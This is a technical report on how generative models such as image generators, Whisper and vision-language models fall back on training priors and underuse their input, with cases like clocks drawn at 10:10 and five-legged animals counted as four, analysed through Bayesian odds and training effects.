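# When Generative Models Override Their Input and Revert to Training Priors

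## Conditional generators, their inputs and their priors

A conditional generator is a model that produces an output, such as a text, a picture or a transcript, from an input. Sometimes the output follows the input only loosely and resembles what the model tends to produce anyway. Analog clocks are a well-measured case. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 commercial image models for pictures of three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 most recent models for clocks at 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, giving the times in digits. Only 34% of their images had all three clocks right, and 21% still had all three at 10:10. Flux.2 Pro, Flux.2 Max and MAI Image 2.5 drew 10:10 on every dial whether or not the prompt gave a time. In six images from a pilot run, the requested time was printed on the dial,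 for instance in the date window, while the hands stayed at 10:10.

Older models do worse. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) found that four of them placed both clock hands within six degrees of the requested time in fewer than 1% of images. When asked for a given fraction of a round object, such models often drew the whole object or an ordinary slice. But two current models in Cazzaniga's study, GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst, drew every requested time correctly.

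The habit probably comes from advertising. Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues (2017) note in *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches* that watch advertisements have commonly shown 10:10 since the 1950s, and the training sets of image models presumably contain many such photographs. Cazzaniga's experiment measures how hard the habit is to change but does not test this explanation.

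### Chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers

A conditional generator assigns a probability p(x|c) to each possible output x, given an input c. The user usually sees a random draw from these probabilities, or else the most probable output. For a chatbot, c is the conversation so far and x is the reply, which the model builds one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For an image generator, c is the prompt and x is the picture. Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, with the prompt influencing each step.

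Whisper, an open speech recogniser from OpenAI, also fits the definition, even though a recording has a correct transcript. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it to predict transcripts from 680,000 hours of internet audio. An encoder processes 30 seconds of sound at a time, and a decoder writes text token by token, using the encoded sound and the text it has already written. Radford and colleagues call the decoder "an audio-conditional language model", and it often writes text even when there is no speech to transcribe. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper on 301,317 recordings without speech and got words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth, which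 Barański and colleagues connect with the video transcripts in Whisper's training data. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested 42 near-silent clips of bare room tone and found words in the output for 61.9% of them.

### Prior odds and evidence

Bayes' rule states how evidence should change the probabilities of competing possibilities. Its odds form compares two of them at a time. For two outputs x₁ and x₂ and an input c,

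p(x₁|c) / p(x₂|c) = p(x₁) / p(x₂) × p(c|x₁) / p(c|x₂)

or, in words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds between the two outputs before the input counts for anything. The likelihood ratio is the evidence: how much better the input fits one output than the other. Posterior odds are what remains after both have had their effect.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model draws 10:10 a hundred times as often as 2:35 when the prompt gives no time, and a user asks for 2:35. If the request fits a picture of 2:35 a thousand times better than a picture of 10:10, the resulting odds are ten to one in favor of 2:35. If it fits only ten times better, the odds are ten to one in favor of 10:10. The request favors 2:35 in both cases, but in the second it is too weak to overcome the prior.

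Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, use this form to model a chatbot's log-odds between candidate answers as the sum of a prior term that is the same for every prompt, an evidence term specific to the prompt, and noise. To isolate the prior term, they gave small open models random strings of letters and asked how many places in the alphabet a cipher had shifted them. A random string favours none of the 26 possible shifts, but the models chose some shifts more often than others, and each model had different favourites.

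A mode is a kind of output to which a distribution gives high probability. For most image models, 10:10 is a mode for the time shown on clocks. The strength of a mode does not by itself determine what a model produces when a user asks for something else. In Cazzaniga's data, Grok Imagine 2.0 and Krea 2 each set 21 of 27 dials to 10:10 when the prompt gave no time. When the prompt gave the times in digits, Grok Imagine 2.0 got all three clocks right in eight of nine images, and Krea 2 did so in none. Nine images per model is a small sample, and a wrong clock does not necessarily show 10:10, but the results are what one would expect if the two models had similar priors and used the input very differently.

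Changing the evidence can also improve the output without changing the prior. When Cazzaniga attached a drawing of three dials with the correct hand positions, the share of fully correct images rose to 75% among the current models that accept such attachments. MAI Image 2.5 went from zero correct images out of nine to nine out of nine. Carefully describing the hand positions in words had worked no better than using digits. Part of the improvement may have come from a simpler style, because some models also copied the drawing's flat look and a plain dial may be easier to draw.

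In this report, weak conditioning means that an input changes the odds between possible outputs only slightly. Sometimes the input lacks the information needed to choose between them. Early versions of Whisper wrote plausible but nearly always wrong names for speakers, because many training transcripts included names and half a minute of audio seldom reveals one. In other cases, as with the clocks, the input contains the answer but the model makes little use of it. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes an extreme result in which unrelated prompts to the image generator Midjourney returned the same picture with minor variations.

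Inputs range continuously from decisive to empty. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave a language model sentences that began "In the Louvre, we can find the" and made the place steadily vaguer, ending with "In this world". The vaguer the place, the more the model's prediction for the next word depended on how common each word is in general text.

Relying on a prior is not in itself a defect. *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) treats human memory as inference from a noisy impression. The best estimate of a fish's width, for example, lies between the impression and the average width of fish seen before. Estimating this way pulls every answer toward the average but makes the answers more accurate overall.

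### Three things called "the prior"

So far, "prior" has meant what a trained model produces when the input does not constrain the output. The literature also uses the word for two other things, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

One of these is frequency in the training data, for example the share of clock photographs that show 10:10. This frequency is a property of the dataset and does not depend on any model trained on it.

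The output prior, written p(x), belongs to the trained model. For many image models it is directly available. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network with the input present most of the time and an empty placeholder otherwise, so that it can generate with or without an input. *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* (2025) uses "prior" in this sense. A chatbot has no equally natural empty input, so researchers use a minimal question instead. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, put 96 such questions to 105 chatbots. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to "Name a tree". The question limits the answer to trees but doesn't favor oaks over larches, so the preference for oaks has to come from the model.

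*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) defines inductive bias, from a Bayesian perspective, as the assumptions made about the desired function before observing any data. Part of this bias comes from the network's design, and which design works better depends on the data and the task.

Parikh's census is evidence that the output prior does not simply copy the training frequencies. The most popular answer was also the most common word in general text in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 answers to the question about vegetables. If the chatbots had drawn from the same set of answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have made up 12% of responses on average, but it made up 63%. The comparison is limited because a word's frequency in all text is not its frequency as an answer to such a question, which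 the census does not measure. Frequency does have some influence, since the more common words within a category tended to be the more popular answers.

Training after the first, general stage is one reason for the gap. In several open models with published intermediate versions, Parikh found that fine-tuning on example answers was the largest single step toward the answers that all chatbots share. Later training on human preferences can have the same effect, because raters tend to favour conventional answers even when the alternatives are equally correct, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). The paper also finds that concentration on a few outputs is not inevitable, and that some models are more varied than the data they should match. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer show more directly that training can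 change a default. They fine-tuned language models toward one side of questions about cultural values, and that side became the default even where the original model had leaned the other way.

The output prior also differs from the inductive bias. Liu and colleagues tested successive saved versions of one family of models and found that the preference for common words was absent before training and formed within the first few thousand steps, so the models learned it. An inductive bias can also be acquired. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) describes networks that first acquired a chosen inductive bias and could then learn from a few examples of language data.

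The distinction between output prior and inductive bias matters most when outputs become inputs. Psychologists study this in serial reproduction, where each person reconstructs what the previous person produced, and in iterated learning, where each learner infers a rule from the previous learner's data. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) separates two versions of this loop for machines. In the first, a model's answers are fed back to it as new prompts while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. This loop brings out the output prior of that one model. In the second, a new model is trained on the old one's outputs, so the learner's inductive bias affects every generation. Researchers worry that this second loop leads to model collapse, the loss of rare content over repeated rounds of training. The two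 loops are harder to distinguish when the new model starts from the old model's weights, because part of the old output prior then becomes the new learner's bias.

### Where the Bayesian description stops

Training does not require a model to store a prior in one place and weigh evidence against it in another, although the discussion so far treats models that way. A network learns to predict outputs from inputs, and any internal organisation that predicts well will do. Cheng and colleagues therefore call their Bayesian model a surrogate. The prior they recover summarises the network's behaviour and need not exist inside it.

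The odds form is informative only if a prior measured once continues to fit the model's behaviour across many inputs, because anyone can divide p(x|c) by p(x) for any model and call the result "evidence". For a consistent set of probabilities, this ratio would be proportional to p(c|x), the probability of the input given the output. But Ho and Salimans warn that a network's two learned estimates, one with the input and one without, need not correspond to any classifier.

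Language models also update differently from an ideal Bayesian when the task is explicitly to weigh evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares the models' probabilities with an exact calculation on two tasks. Without step-by-step reasoning, their probabilities were far from correct after only a few pieces of evidence. Reasoning made them more accurate. The models generally set up Bayes' rule correctly but then made arithmetic mistakes.

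Networks can, however, hold a separate prior. Liu and colleagues found a single direction in the last layer of several model families that encodes the word frequencies of general text. A prediction can then be written as those frequencies, raised to some power, times a term that depends on the context. The power falls as coherent text accumulates, but it stayed high when they scrambled the words of a passage, so it depends on the amount of usable information rather than the length of the text. This prior covers only the frequencies of single tokens, which don't explain well why chatbots answer "oak" or "carrot".

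The rest of this report addresses three questions. When an instruction asks for something that training made unlikely, how often does the model follow its output prior instead, and what changes the result? Where do outputs drift when they are fed back into a fixed model or used to train a new one? And since a single generated clock with the wrong time doesn't show how strong the prior is, what measurements would distinguish a strong prior from an input the model barely used?

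## When use of the prior becomes overriding the input

An output overrides its input when it follows the prior although the input, properly used, would have decided otherwise. Bayes' rule supplies the standard of proper use: the evidence multiplies the prior odds at full strength. A model that neglects its input behaves as if something had weakened the evidence first, and one number can express by how much:

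p(x|c) ∝ p(x) × p(c|x)^β

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the likelihood exponent. When β is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. When β is 0, the input has no effect on the output. Between 0 and 1, the model underuses the input. Values above 1 exaggerate the input's effect, which is roughly the aim of guidance, a sampling method for image generators. This scale is a convention chosen for clarity, and the experiments below report accuracies and error rates rather than values of β.

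Suppose that a model with no input favours a common output over a rare one by 99 to 1, and that a user's input fits the rare output 20 times better. The odds for the rare output are then 20 to 99, so it should appear only 17% of the time. A user who wanted the rare output usually won't get it, but the model has made no error, because the input is too weak to overturn the prior odds. Now suppose the user asks for the rare output explicitly, and the request fits it 10,000 times better. The odds become 10,000 to 99, and the rare output should appear 99% of the time. If it appears only half the time, the model has underused the request. Even odds require 10,000^β = 99, so β is about 0.5. This exponent amounts to a square root, so the model has treated evidence of 10,000 to 1 as if it were only 100 to 1.

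The same exponent is much harder to notice when the input is weak. With a β of 0.5, the 20-to-1 input would produce the rare output 4% of the time instead of 17%, and detecting the difference would take dozens of samples. Override is therefore easiest to detect in explicit requests for rare things.

These percentages assume that the model samples at random from its probabilities. A system that always returns its most probable output, as speech recognisers often do, would return the common output every time in the 20-to-1 case, and would be right to do so. A more serious problem is that different causes can produce the same output frequency. A model that produces the rare output half the time may have a β of 0.5, or it may apply Bayes' rule perfectly to a request that it has misread as a vague one, favouring the rare output by only 99 to 1.

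### Why estimates should lean toward the average

For numerical estimates, proper use of the prior has an exact formula. Xu and Griffiths derive it for their example of a fish's width. Let μ0 be the average width of fish seen before and σ0 their spread (standard deviation). Let x be the viewer's impression of the new fish and σx the typical size of the error in such impressions. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

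λx + (1−λ)μ0, with λ = 1/(1 + σx²/σ0²)

The share 1−λ is the prior weight. It grows when impressions are noisy and shrinks when fish vary a lot.

If fish average 30 mm in width with a spread of 4 mm, and impressions also err by about 4 mm, then λ is one half, and an impression of 38 mm should lead to an estimate of 34 mm. Ordinary fish greatly outnumber very wide ones, so an impression of 38 mm more often comes from a narrower fish that looked too wide than from a wider fish that looked too narrow. This compromise has an average squared error of 8, compared with 16 for always reporting the raw impression or for ignoring the fish and always answering 30.

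This gain comes with larger errors on unusual fish. If a fish is 42 mm wide, the compromise averages 36 mm, and its expected squared error is 40, against 16 for the raw impression. In this example, about one fish in twelve is unusual enough for the compromise to do worse than the raw impression. An experimenter who tests only rare cases will therefore find a bias even in a system that makes the best possible use of a noisy input.

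Override begins when the weight on the prior exceeds 1−λ. Raising the evidence to the power β has the same effect here as dividing σx² by β. With β = 0.5, λ falls from a half to a third, and the impression of 38 mm now gives an estimate of about 33 mm. The average squared error rises only from 8 to 8.9, so moderate override adds little error overall, and most of the added error is in unusual cases.

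### Other causes of a common output

A model may return the common output because the request doesn't specify which output is wanted. One can check this by giving people the same input. If nearly all of them agree on the right output, the input was specific enough.

The model may also have misread the input. If so, it should produce the rare output once the same request is put in different words or a picture that it can interpret. Success would not prove a misreading, though, because a picture may be stronger evidence that overcomes the same low β. Researchers can check more directly with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity to test whether the relevant information is there.

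Another possibility is that the model cannot produce the output at all. Any success shows that it can, whether it comes from worked examples, a reference picture or an easier setting. If a model cannot count five rectangles, there is no reason to attribute its miscount of a dog's legs to its expectations about dogs.

Finally, the model may be refusing the request. A chatbot's refusal is usually explicit, but an image generator may just return something else. One can test for this by asking for something equally rare that no content rule could plausibly forbid, since refusals should depend on the rules and not on how rare the request is. Clocks at 2:35 and dogs with five legs are harmless, so refusal is an unlikely explanation for most of the failures below.

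### Prompts that the model cannot interpret

Midjourney's default images are mostly a case of misreading, though they look like extreme override. For *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, researchers wrote 130 prompts that the model would probably not recognise, such as invented names, misspelled words, web addresses and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Among the resulting 520 images they identified ten recurring pictures, including a woman with a bird in place of a hat. The Finnish word "hevonen" ("horse") is specific to a Finn, but if the model has not learned it, the word hardly changes the odds between pictures. By Bayes' rule, the model should then fall back on a picture with a high prior probability. When the researchers put such words into longer prompts with familiar ones, the images followed the familiar words, so the model did use the input that it could interpret.

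The recurring pictures also partly result from the experiment's design. All 520 images started from the same random seed, the number that fixes the initial noise, and other seeds led to different default images. The researchers then searched 757,728 images that Midjourney users had made with prompts of at most 25 characters. Just under 5% belonged to groups of similar images with unrelated prompts, but none of the ten original pictures turned up. The researchers warn against treating this share as the general frequency of default images, because they had excluded longer prompts.

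A model's default can even satisfy the user. The researchers replaced "raven" with the nonsense word "Greagoft" in a prompt for a woman with a black raven on her head. The 48 people who saw the result with the original prompt rated it 4.9 out of 7 on average, slightly higher than a picture made from an unaltered prompt. The model's tendency to produce women with birds on their heads may have raised the rating.

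### Words where nobody speaks

Whisper's invented transcripts are closer to true override. A silent recording fits an empty transcript far better than it fits "thank you", and a human listener would have no doubt that nothing was said. Zolkepli found that Whisper large-v3 produced words for 97% of 600 music clips, 90% of 1,168 clips of other sounds without speech, and most silent clips.

When Whisper transcribes audio without speech, the words it writes depend little on the sound. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 recordings without speech to different lengths. Whisper wrote words for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions. When it wrote words, they matched what it had written for the original recording less than a third of the time. At the shortest and longest lengths, at least 84% of the invented texts were on a list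 of the 30 most common.

The problem also affects real speech with pauses. According to Zolkepli's summary, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper in 2024 to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, an archive for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses.

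When Whisper writes text for a silent recording, it may have failed to detect the silence, or it may have detected it and written anyway. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that activity in the encoder separates recordings that lead to invented text from those that do not. By shifting this activity while the model ran, they reduced the rate of invented text on recordings without speech from 87% to 27% for large-v3, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. The encoder therefore contains the relevant information, and the decoder can respond to it. Inability may still play some part, because in Zolkepli's tests the three original OpenAI versions wrote at least a full stop for every one of 1,810 clips without speech, so they seem nearly unable to produce a completely empty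 transcript.

Attempts to retrain Whisper show the difference between changing a prior and improving the use of evidence. The software group Mesolitica added non-speech audio to the training data of a Malay version, which then wrote words for only 17% of the silent clips. But when a voice did say one of the stock phrases, this version transcribed it correctly only 41% of the time, compared with 70% for the base model. The added audio had replaced a prior in favour of text with one against it. Zolkepli trained Whisper on both non-speech audio and synthetic recordings of the stock phrases. The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and transcribed 83% of the spoken phrases correctly. Since both errors fell, this model must distinguish speech from silence better. It still wrote words for 48% of real-world recordings without voices, down from nearly all of them.

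Newer recognisers have the same weakness to a lesser degree, although the rates are hard to compare because the test recordings differ. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25% of a set of noise recordings, while a model trained to account for uncertainty in the signal did so for 4.5%. Users can also remove the stretches without speech before running the recogniser. When Barański and colleagues did this with Whisper, the share of files with detected inventions fell from about 21% to 0.2%.

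### Animals with too many legs

When a vision-language model overrides the picture it is asked about, it commonly gives the answer that would be right for a more familiar version. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of well-known things by giving dogs a fifth leg, adding a stripe to the Adidas logo and removing pieces from chessboards. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17% overall and 2% for animals, and 76% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues tested later, reached 31% over all the tasks.

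*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea with newer models and 554 pairs of pictures, most with small numbers of parts to count. People answered correctly for 97.5% of the altered pictures after seeing each for a few seconds, so the pictures were clear enough. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, 16 models averaged 92% on the ordinary pictures and 50% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 97%, but got 48% of the altered ones right. The best model on the altered pictures, Gemma 4 31B, reached 65%. Switching reasoning on in four of the open models added only about four points.

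The usual number accounted for 77% of the errors on altered pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that poor counting would have produced a wider spread of wrong numbers. That does not follow if the model also has a prior. A model with a noisy impression of five legs and a strong prior for four should answer "four", for the same reason that a noisy impression of a wide fish should lead to a narrower estimate. Showing that the prior overrode the input requires separate evidence that the model can count well enough.

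Vo and colleagues looked for such evidence inside a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision. A probe on its image encoder distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95% accuracy, while the full model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged ones. This rules out the simplest kind of misreading, in which the encoder misses the extra leg. But the probe was trained on thousands of labelled pictures, and the full model was only 66% accurate even at telling four plain rectangles from five, so part of its problem is turning the encoder's output into a number.

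Worked examples provide a better test, because they can bring out a skill that the model already has. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put 16 pictures with correct answers before each question about counts, colours, shapes, directions or positions. For Qwen3-VL 235B, the examples raised accuracy by 27 points on altered pictures and by 3 on ordinary ones. If the examples had merely explained the answer format, both scores should have risen about equally. The examples did not reliably help with counting 8 to 16 simple shapes, which have no familiar answer, because the model lacked that skill and a few examples could not teach it.

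However, about half of the examples showed altered pictures, which is evidence to the model that odd pictures are common in the test. The examples may therefore have lowered the prior odds as well as raising β. Accuracy on ordinary animals fell by 6 to 7 points in the two largest models, which fits this interpretation, since an imperfect counter would make more mistakes if it relied less on a prior that was usually right. Another experiment avoids this problem by giving no examples. Wang and colleagues blocked the parts of the image representation that identified the animal, and Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 41% to 59%. Blocking the same number of random parts helped less, so at least some of the errors came from recognising the animal and not from an inability to count.

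The balance between the two causes differs from model to model. Vo and colleagues showed two models a pair of labelled examples and told them that the animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1 went from 10% to 61% correct, so much of its error had come from its expectations rather than from an inability to count. o4-mini gave the usual number in only 13% of its answers, down from 97%, but its accuracy reached only 8%. Most of its answers were now other wrong numbers, which suggests that it could not reliably count the legs even when it stopped giving the usual answer.

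### Rare versions of common objects

Image generators can override a prompt that describes something unusual by drawing the usual version. A wine glass filled to the brim is a popular example, although the evidence for it seems largely anecdotal. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) lists a cup "filled to the brim with hot coffee" among prompts that illustrate failures of commercial models, but gives no failure rate for it. Vo and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the normal four rings when asked for an Audi with five. A rule that protects trademarks is unlikely to explain this, since the model drew the genuine logo.

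Clocks offer better measurements. Güzelant and colleagues asked for many different times and found that 48% of the readable clocks from Flux.2 and 47% of those from Gemini Nano Banana showed 10:10. A time such as 2:35 is specific and harmless, so the remaining explanations are misreading, inability and override. Cazzaniga's experiment, which attached a drawing of the dials, tests for inability. Flux.3 Image drew no correct set of clocks from text alone but seven out of nine with the drawing, so it can produce the hand positions. Nano Banana Pro can evidently draw the times, but not reliably, and the drawing made little difference. With the drawing, it got one image out of nine right in one run and eight out of 18 in another run on a different platform, where text alone had produced between three and seven.

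Separating misreading from override is harder. Even the models that printed the requested time on the dial may not have learned how "2:35" corresponds to the angles of the two hands. Without that connection, the request would be weak evidence about the hands, however clear it is to a reader. Describing the angles in words supplies the connection, so override is more plausible given that the description didn't help. This doesn't prove override, because image models also have trouble with spatial descriptions in general. The two GPT 2.5 models show that the problem is not inherent in image generation.

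Editing also suggests that models can often draw rare objects. To make their test pictures, Alzahrani and colleagues had Nano Banana draw an ordinary subject, then asked it to change the number of parts. They made all 554 altered pictures this way, including a rabbit with four ears, although they had to regenerate those that failed inspection.

Other rare requests do seem to be beyond the models' ability. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) describes tests of whether image models can follow altered rules, such as gravity that pulls to the left, in simple symbolic pictures. Most models scored low even though the pictures required little drawing skill. Models that handled the ordinary rules better often handled the altered ones better too, so part of the failure is a general difficulty applying rules to pictures.

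## How training leaves the input too little influence

In principle, training should teach a generator to use its input fully. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the matching output for each input more probable, and a model that ignored informative inputs would predict worse than one that used them. With enough data and a large enough network, the model would learn the training set's exact p(x|c), the distribution of outputs x given an input c. Override can still arise because the training set may pair pictures with uninformative captions and because real training falls short of this ideal.

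### Captions that leave things out

Suppose half of the training photographs with "2:35" in the caption show a clock at 10:10, because the caption gives a train's departure time and the clock is in an advertisement. A model that has learned these data perfectly will draw 10:10 half the time when a user asks for 2:35. Its likelihood exponent, measured against the training set, is 1. The user still sees an override, because the user is asking for a clock that shows 2:35, while "2:35" in the captions often referred to something else.

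Captions that are accurate but incomplete can also leave the input too little influence. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) showed this in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, using pictures of a single shape that was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training set contained four of the eight combinations: large red circles, small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles. They then asked a diffusion model for the other four. Separate classifiers judged the results, and a picture counted as correct only if its shape, colour and size were all right.

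When training supplied the exact hue and size of every shape, the model drew the new combinations correctly 98% of the time. Farid and colleagues then made the training inputs less informative in two ways. They replaced exact values with one of two labels, such as "red" or "blue", which made success on new combinations less stable. They also withheld each fact at random 10% of the time, and the model then usually failed on several of the new combinations. Results were worst when they did both. The model always received all three facts at test time, so the failures came from what it had learned. Asked for a large blue triangle, it tended to draw a realistic large red one, a combination from its training data.

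A likely reason is that training on incomplete inputs teaches a model to guess the missing facts. Every triangle in the training set was red. If the input sometimes omits the colour, a model that has learned to infer "red" from "triangle" predicts better than one that has not. When a user asks for a blue triangle, that association works against the request. If the inputs always gave the colour, the association would not improve the model's predictions.

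Written captions combine both kinds of loss, since words are coarse and people leave things out. Farid and colleagues repeated the experiment with text in place of the numerical factors:

| Training input | Combinations seen in training | New, one fact changed | New, two facts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact factors | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Full text | 74% | 71% | 48% |
| Text with omissions | 77% | 63% | 2% |

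The switch from factors to text also lowered accuracy on familiar combinations, so part of that drop must come from the way the model reads text. Comparing full text with partial text better isolates the effect of missing details. Leaving details out kept accuracy on familiar combinations about the same but nearly eliminated correct small blue triangles, the combination furthest from the training set. Guessing size, color and shape at random would have been correct 12.5% of the time, so the model was consistently drawing something else.

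Models can struggle with rare combinations even when captions are complete. MaskGIT, a model that builds pictures from a fixed vocabulary of image tokens, got only 40% of the new combinations right even when given the exact factors. Farid and colleagues found that models trained to predict continuous values recombined facts much better than those trained to choose among discrete tokens, but the researchers could only speculate about why.

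Large systems show a similar failure, although nobody can control their training data as precisely. In *Beyond Prompts*, Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2026) gave the text-to-3D model TRELLIS varied prompts about the same subject, such as a surgeon sitting and a surgeon sprinting. For some subjects, the shapes came out nearly identical. The ratio of shape variety to prompt variety was 0.5 for surgeons and 1.2 for dancing girls. The two kinds of variety have no common scale, so the difference between subjects is more informative than either number. TRELLIS could reconstruct complex shapes when given the shape itself and an empty prompt, so an inability to represent the geometry does not explain the failure. Chen and colleagues attribute it to prompts unlike those in the training data.

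### Decoders that can do without the input

If the tokens a model has already written predict the next one well, the input adds little to the prediction. Researchers have observed an extreme form of this problem, called posterior collapse, in variational autoencoders.

A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses each example x into a code z, and a decoder that rebuilds x from the code. Training maximises the average of

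E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. In the second, KL measures how far q(z|x), the encoder's distribution over codes for this example, departs from p(z), a fixed distribution that is the same for every example. This term penalizes codes for carrying information about the example. If a code carries five bits about the example, the KL is at least five bits on average.

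If the decoder can already predict each word of a sentence as well as possible from the words before it, a five-bit code adds five bits to the training loss and reduces the decoder's prediction loss by at most five. The code therefore can't lower the total loss, and any imperfection in the encoder means that using the code raises it. Training can minimize the loss by making q(z|x) equal to p(z) for every example, so that the code carries no information about the input and the decoder relies only on the earlier words. Common countermeasures hide some of those words from the decoder during training, or phase in the penalty on the code so that the decoder learns to use the code first.

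Unlike such a code, a prompt carries no penalty for being used. Ignoring an informative prompt therefore always reduces accuracy, so complete collapse is not the best solution. But the reduction can be very small. If a picture has 1,000 tokens, with ten in a row showing an object and the rest showing a plain background, a model that always repeats the previous token is wrong only where the object begins and where it ends.

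Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, found that prompts had too little influence on three models that generate images token by token. When the models always chose the most probable next token, without guidance, prompts such as one for a glass bowl of oranges produced nearly uniform fields of colour. To see why, Zhou and colleagues filled the first fifth of the picture with copies of a single token and let the models continue. The models repeated that token in most of the remaining positions, and adding a prompt did not reduce the repetition. The rate was 73% with a prompt and 68% without one for Lumina-mGPT, 75% either way for LlamaGen, and 55% with a prompt and 52% without one for Emu3.

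This behaviour could occur even if the models made full use of the prompt. The prompt does not determine exactly where the bowl begins in a real picture, so background may be the most probable continuation at every position, even for a perfect predictor. A procedure that always takes the most probable token would then never start the bowl, while random sampling eventually would.

This explanation does not apply to the case Zhou and colleagues analyzed mathematically, a transformer with a single attention layer trained on artificial pictures. In each picture a small object begins at the same position, and the prompt names the object. The prompt, the position and the first background token together determine every later token, so a perfect predictor would make no mistakes. They prove that after training, the model's average loss approaches zero as the pictures get larger, yet the model draws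 only background. They take the low loss as proof that training succeeded. One could also conclude that training failed on the few tokens that depend on the prompt, which barely affect the average because nearly all the others are easy. A suitable amount of guidance recovers every picture exactly, so the trained model does contain the information about the object. The proof covers a very small network under a simplified two-stage training procedure. The experiments on the three large models agree with it but do not establish that the cause is the same.

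### Training images that come back whole

Some prompts make an image generator reproduce a particular training picture almost exactly. A few words in the prompt trigger that picture, and the other words can no longer change the composition. Duplicate pictures in the training set make such copying more likely.

Many countermeasures weaken the prompt's effect, which reduces copying but also loses what the user asked for. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried strengthening the prompt after changing how the model distributes its attention, without retraining it. In most text-to-image models, every region of the picture draws a weighted mixture of information from the prompt's tokens. During the first steps of generation, Joo and colleagues spread each weight over neighbouring tokens so that no single token dominated. Throughout generation,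 they also doubled the weight of the prompt's own tokens and cut the weight of the padding that follows them to a tenth.

On prompts known to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4, this lowered an automatic score of similarity to the training picture from 0.55 to 0.21. It also lowered a score for how well the picture matches the prompt, from 0.303 to 0.269. With the spreading and the reduced padding held fixed, the doubling improved the match to the prompt at about the same level of copying. In one example, a prompt for a blue guitar produced a brown guitar and a blue pillow without the doubling, and a blue guitar with it.

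Joo and colleagues also separated the size of the prompt's effect on each denoising step from its direction. Reducing only the size lowered the copying score from 0.55 to 0.50, while changing only the direction lowered it to 0.34. Copying therefore depends mostly on the direction of the prompt's effect, and changing its size is a poor remedy. The same settings also worked on DeepFloyd IF, a differently built model, where the share of pictures that matched a known training template fell from 39% to 20%, though the pictures again matched the prompt less closely.

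These results are better evidence about copying than about override. A copied picture probably fits its training caption well, so the unmodified model can score highly on prompt matching while it copies. A more direct test of override would change one detail of a memorised caption and check whether the picture changes to match. The blue guitar resembles such a test, but it is only one example.

### Tuning toward typical answers

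Raters' taste for conventional answers can narrow a chatbot's output during preference tuning, its later training on human judgements. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this taste typicality bias and write the reward that a rater gives to an answer x as

r(x, c) = r_true(x, c) + α log p_base(x|c) + noise

where r_true is the answer's real quality, p_base is the model before preference tuning and α is the strength of the bias. Preference tuning looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty κ times its distance from the base model. This problem has a known solution, p_base(x|c) × exp(r(x, c)/κ). Substituting the biased reward, and dropping the noise, gives

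p_tuned(x|c) ∝ p_base(x|c)^γ × exp(r_true(x, c)/κ), with γ = 1 + α/κ

Among equally good answers, any positive α makes the common ones more common. If the base model is three times as likely to produce one joke as another equally good one, and γ is 2, the tuned model is nine times as likely to produce it.

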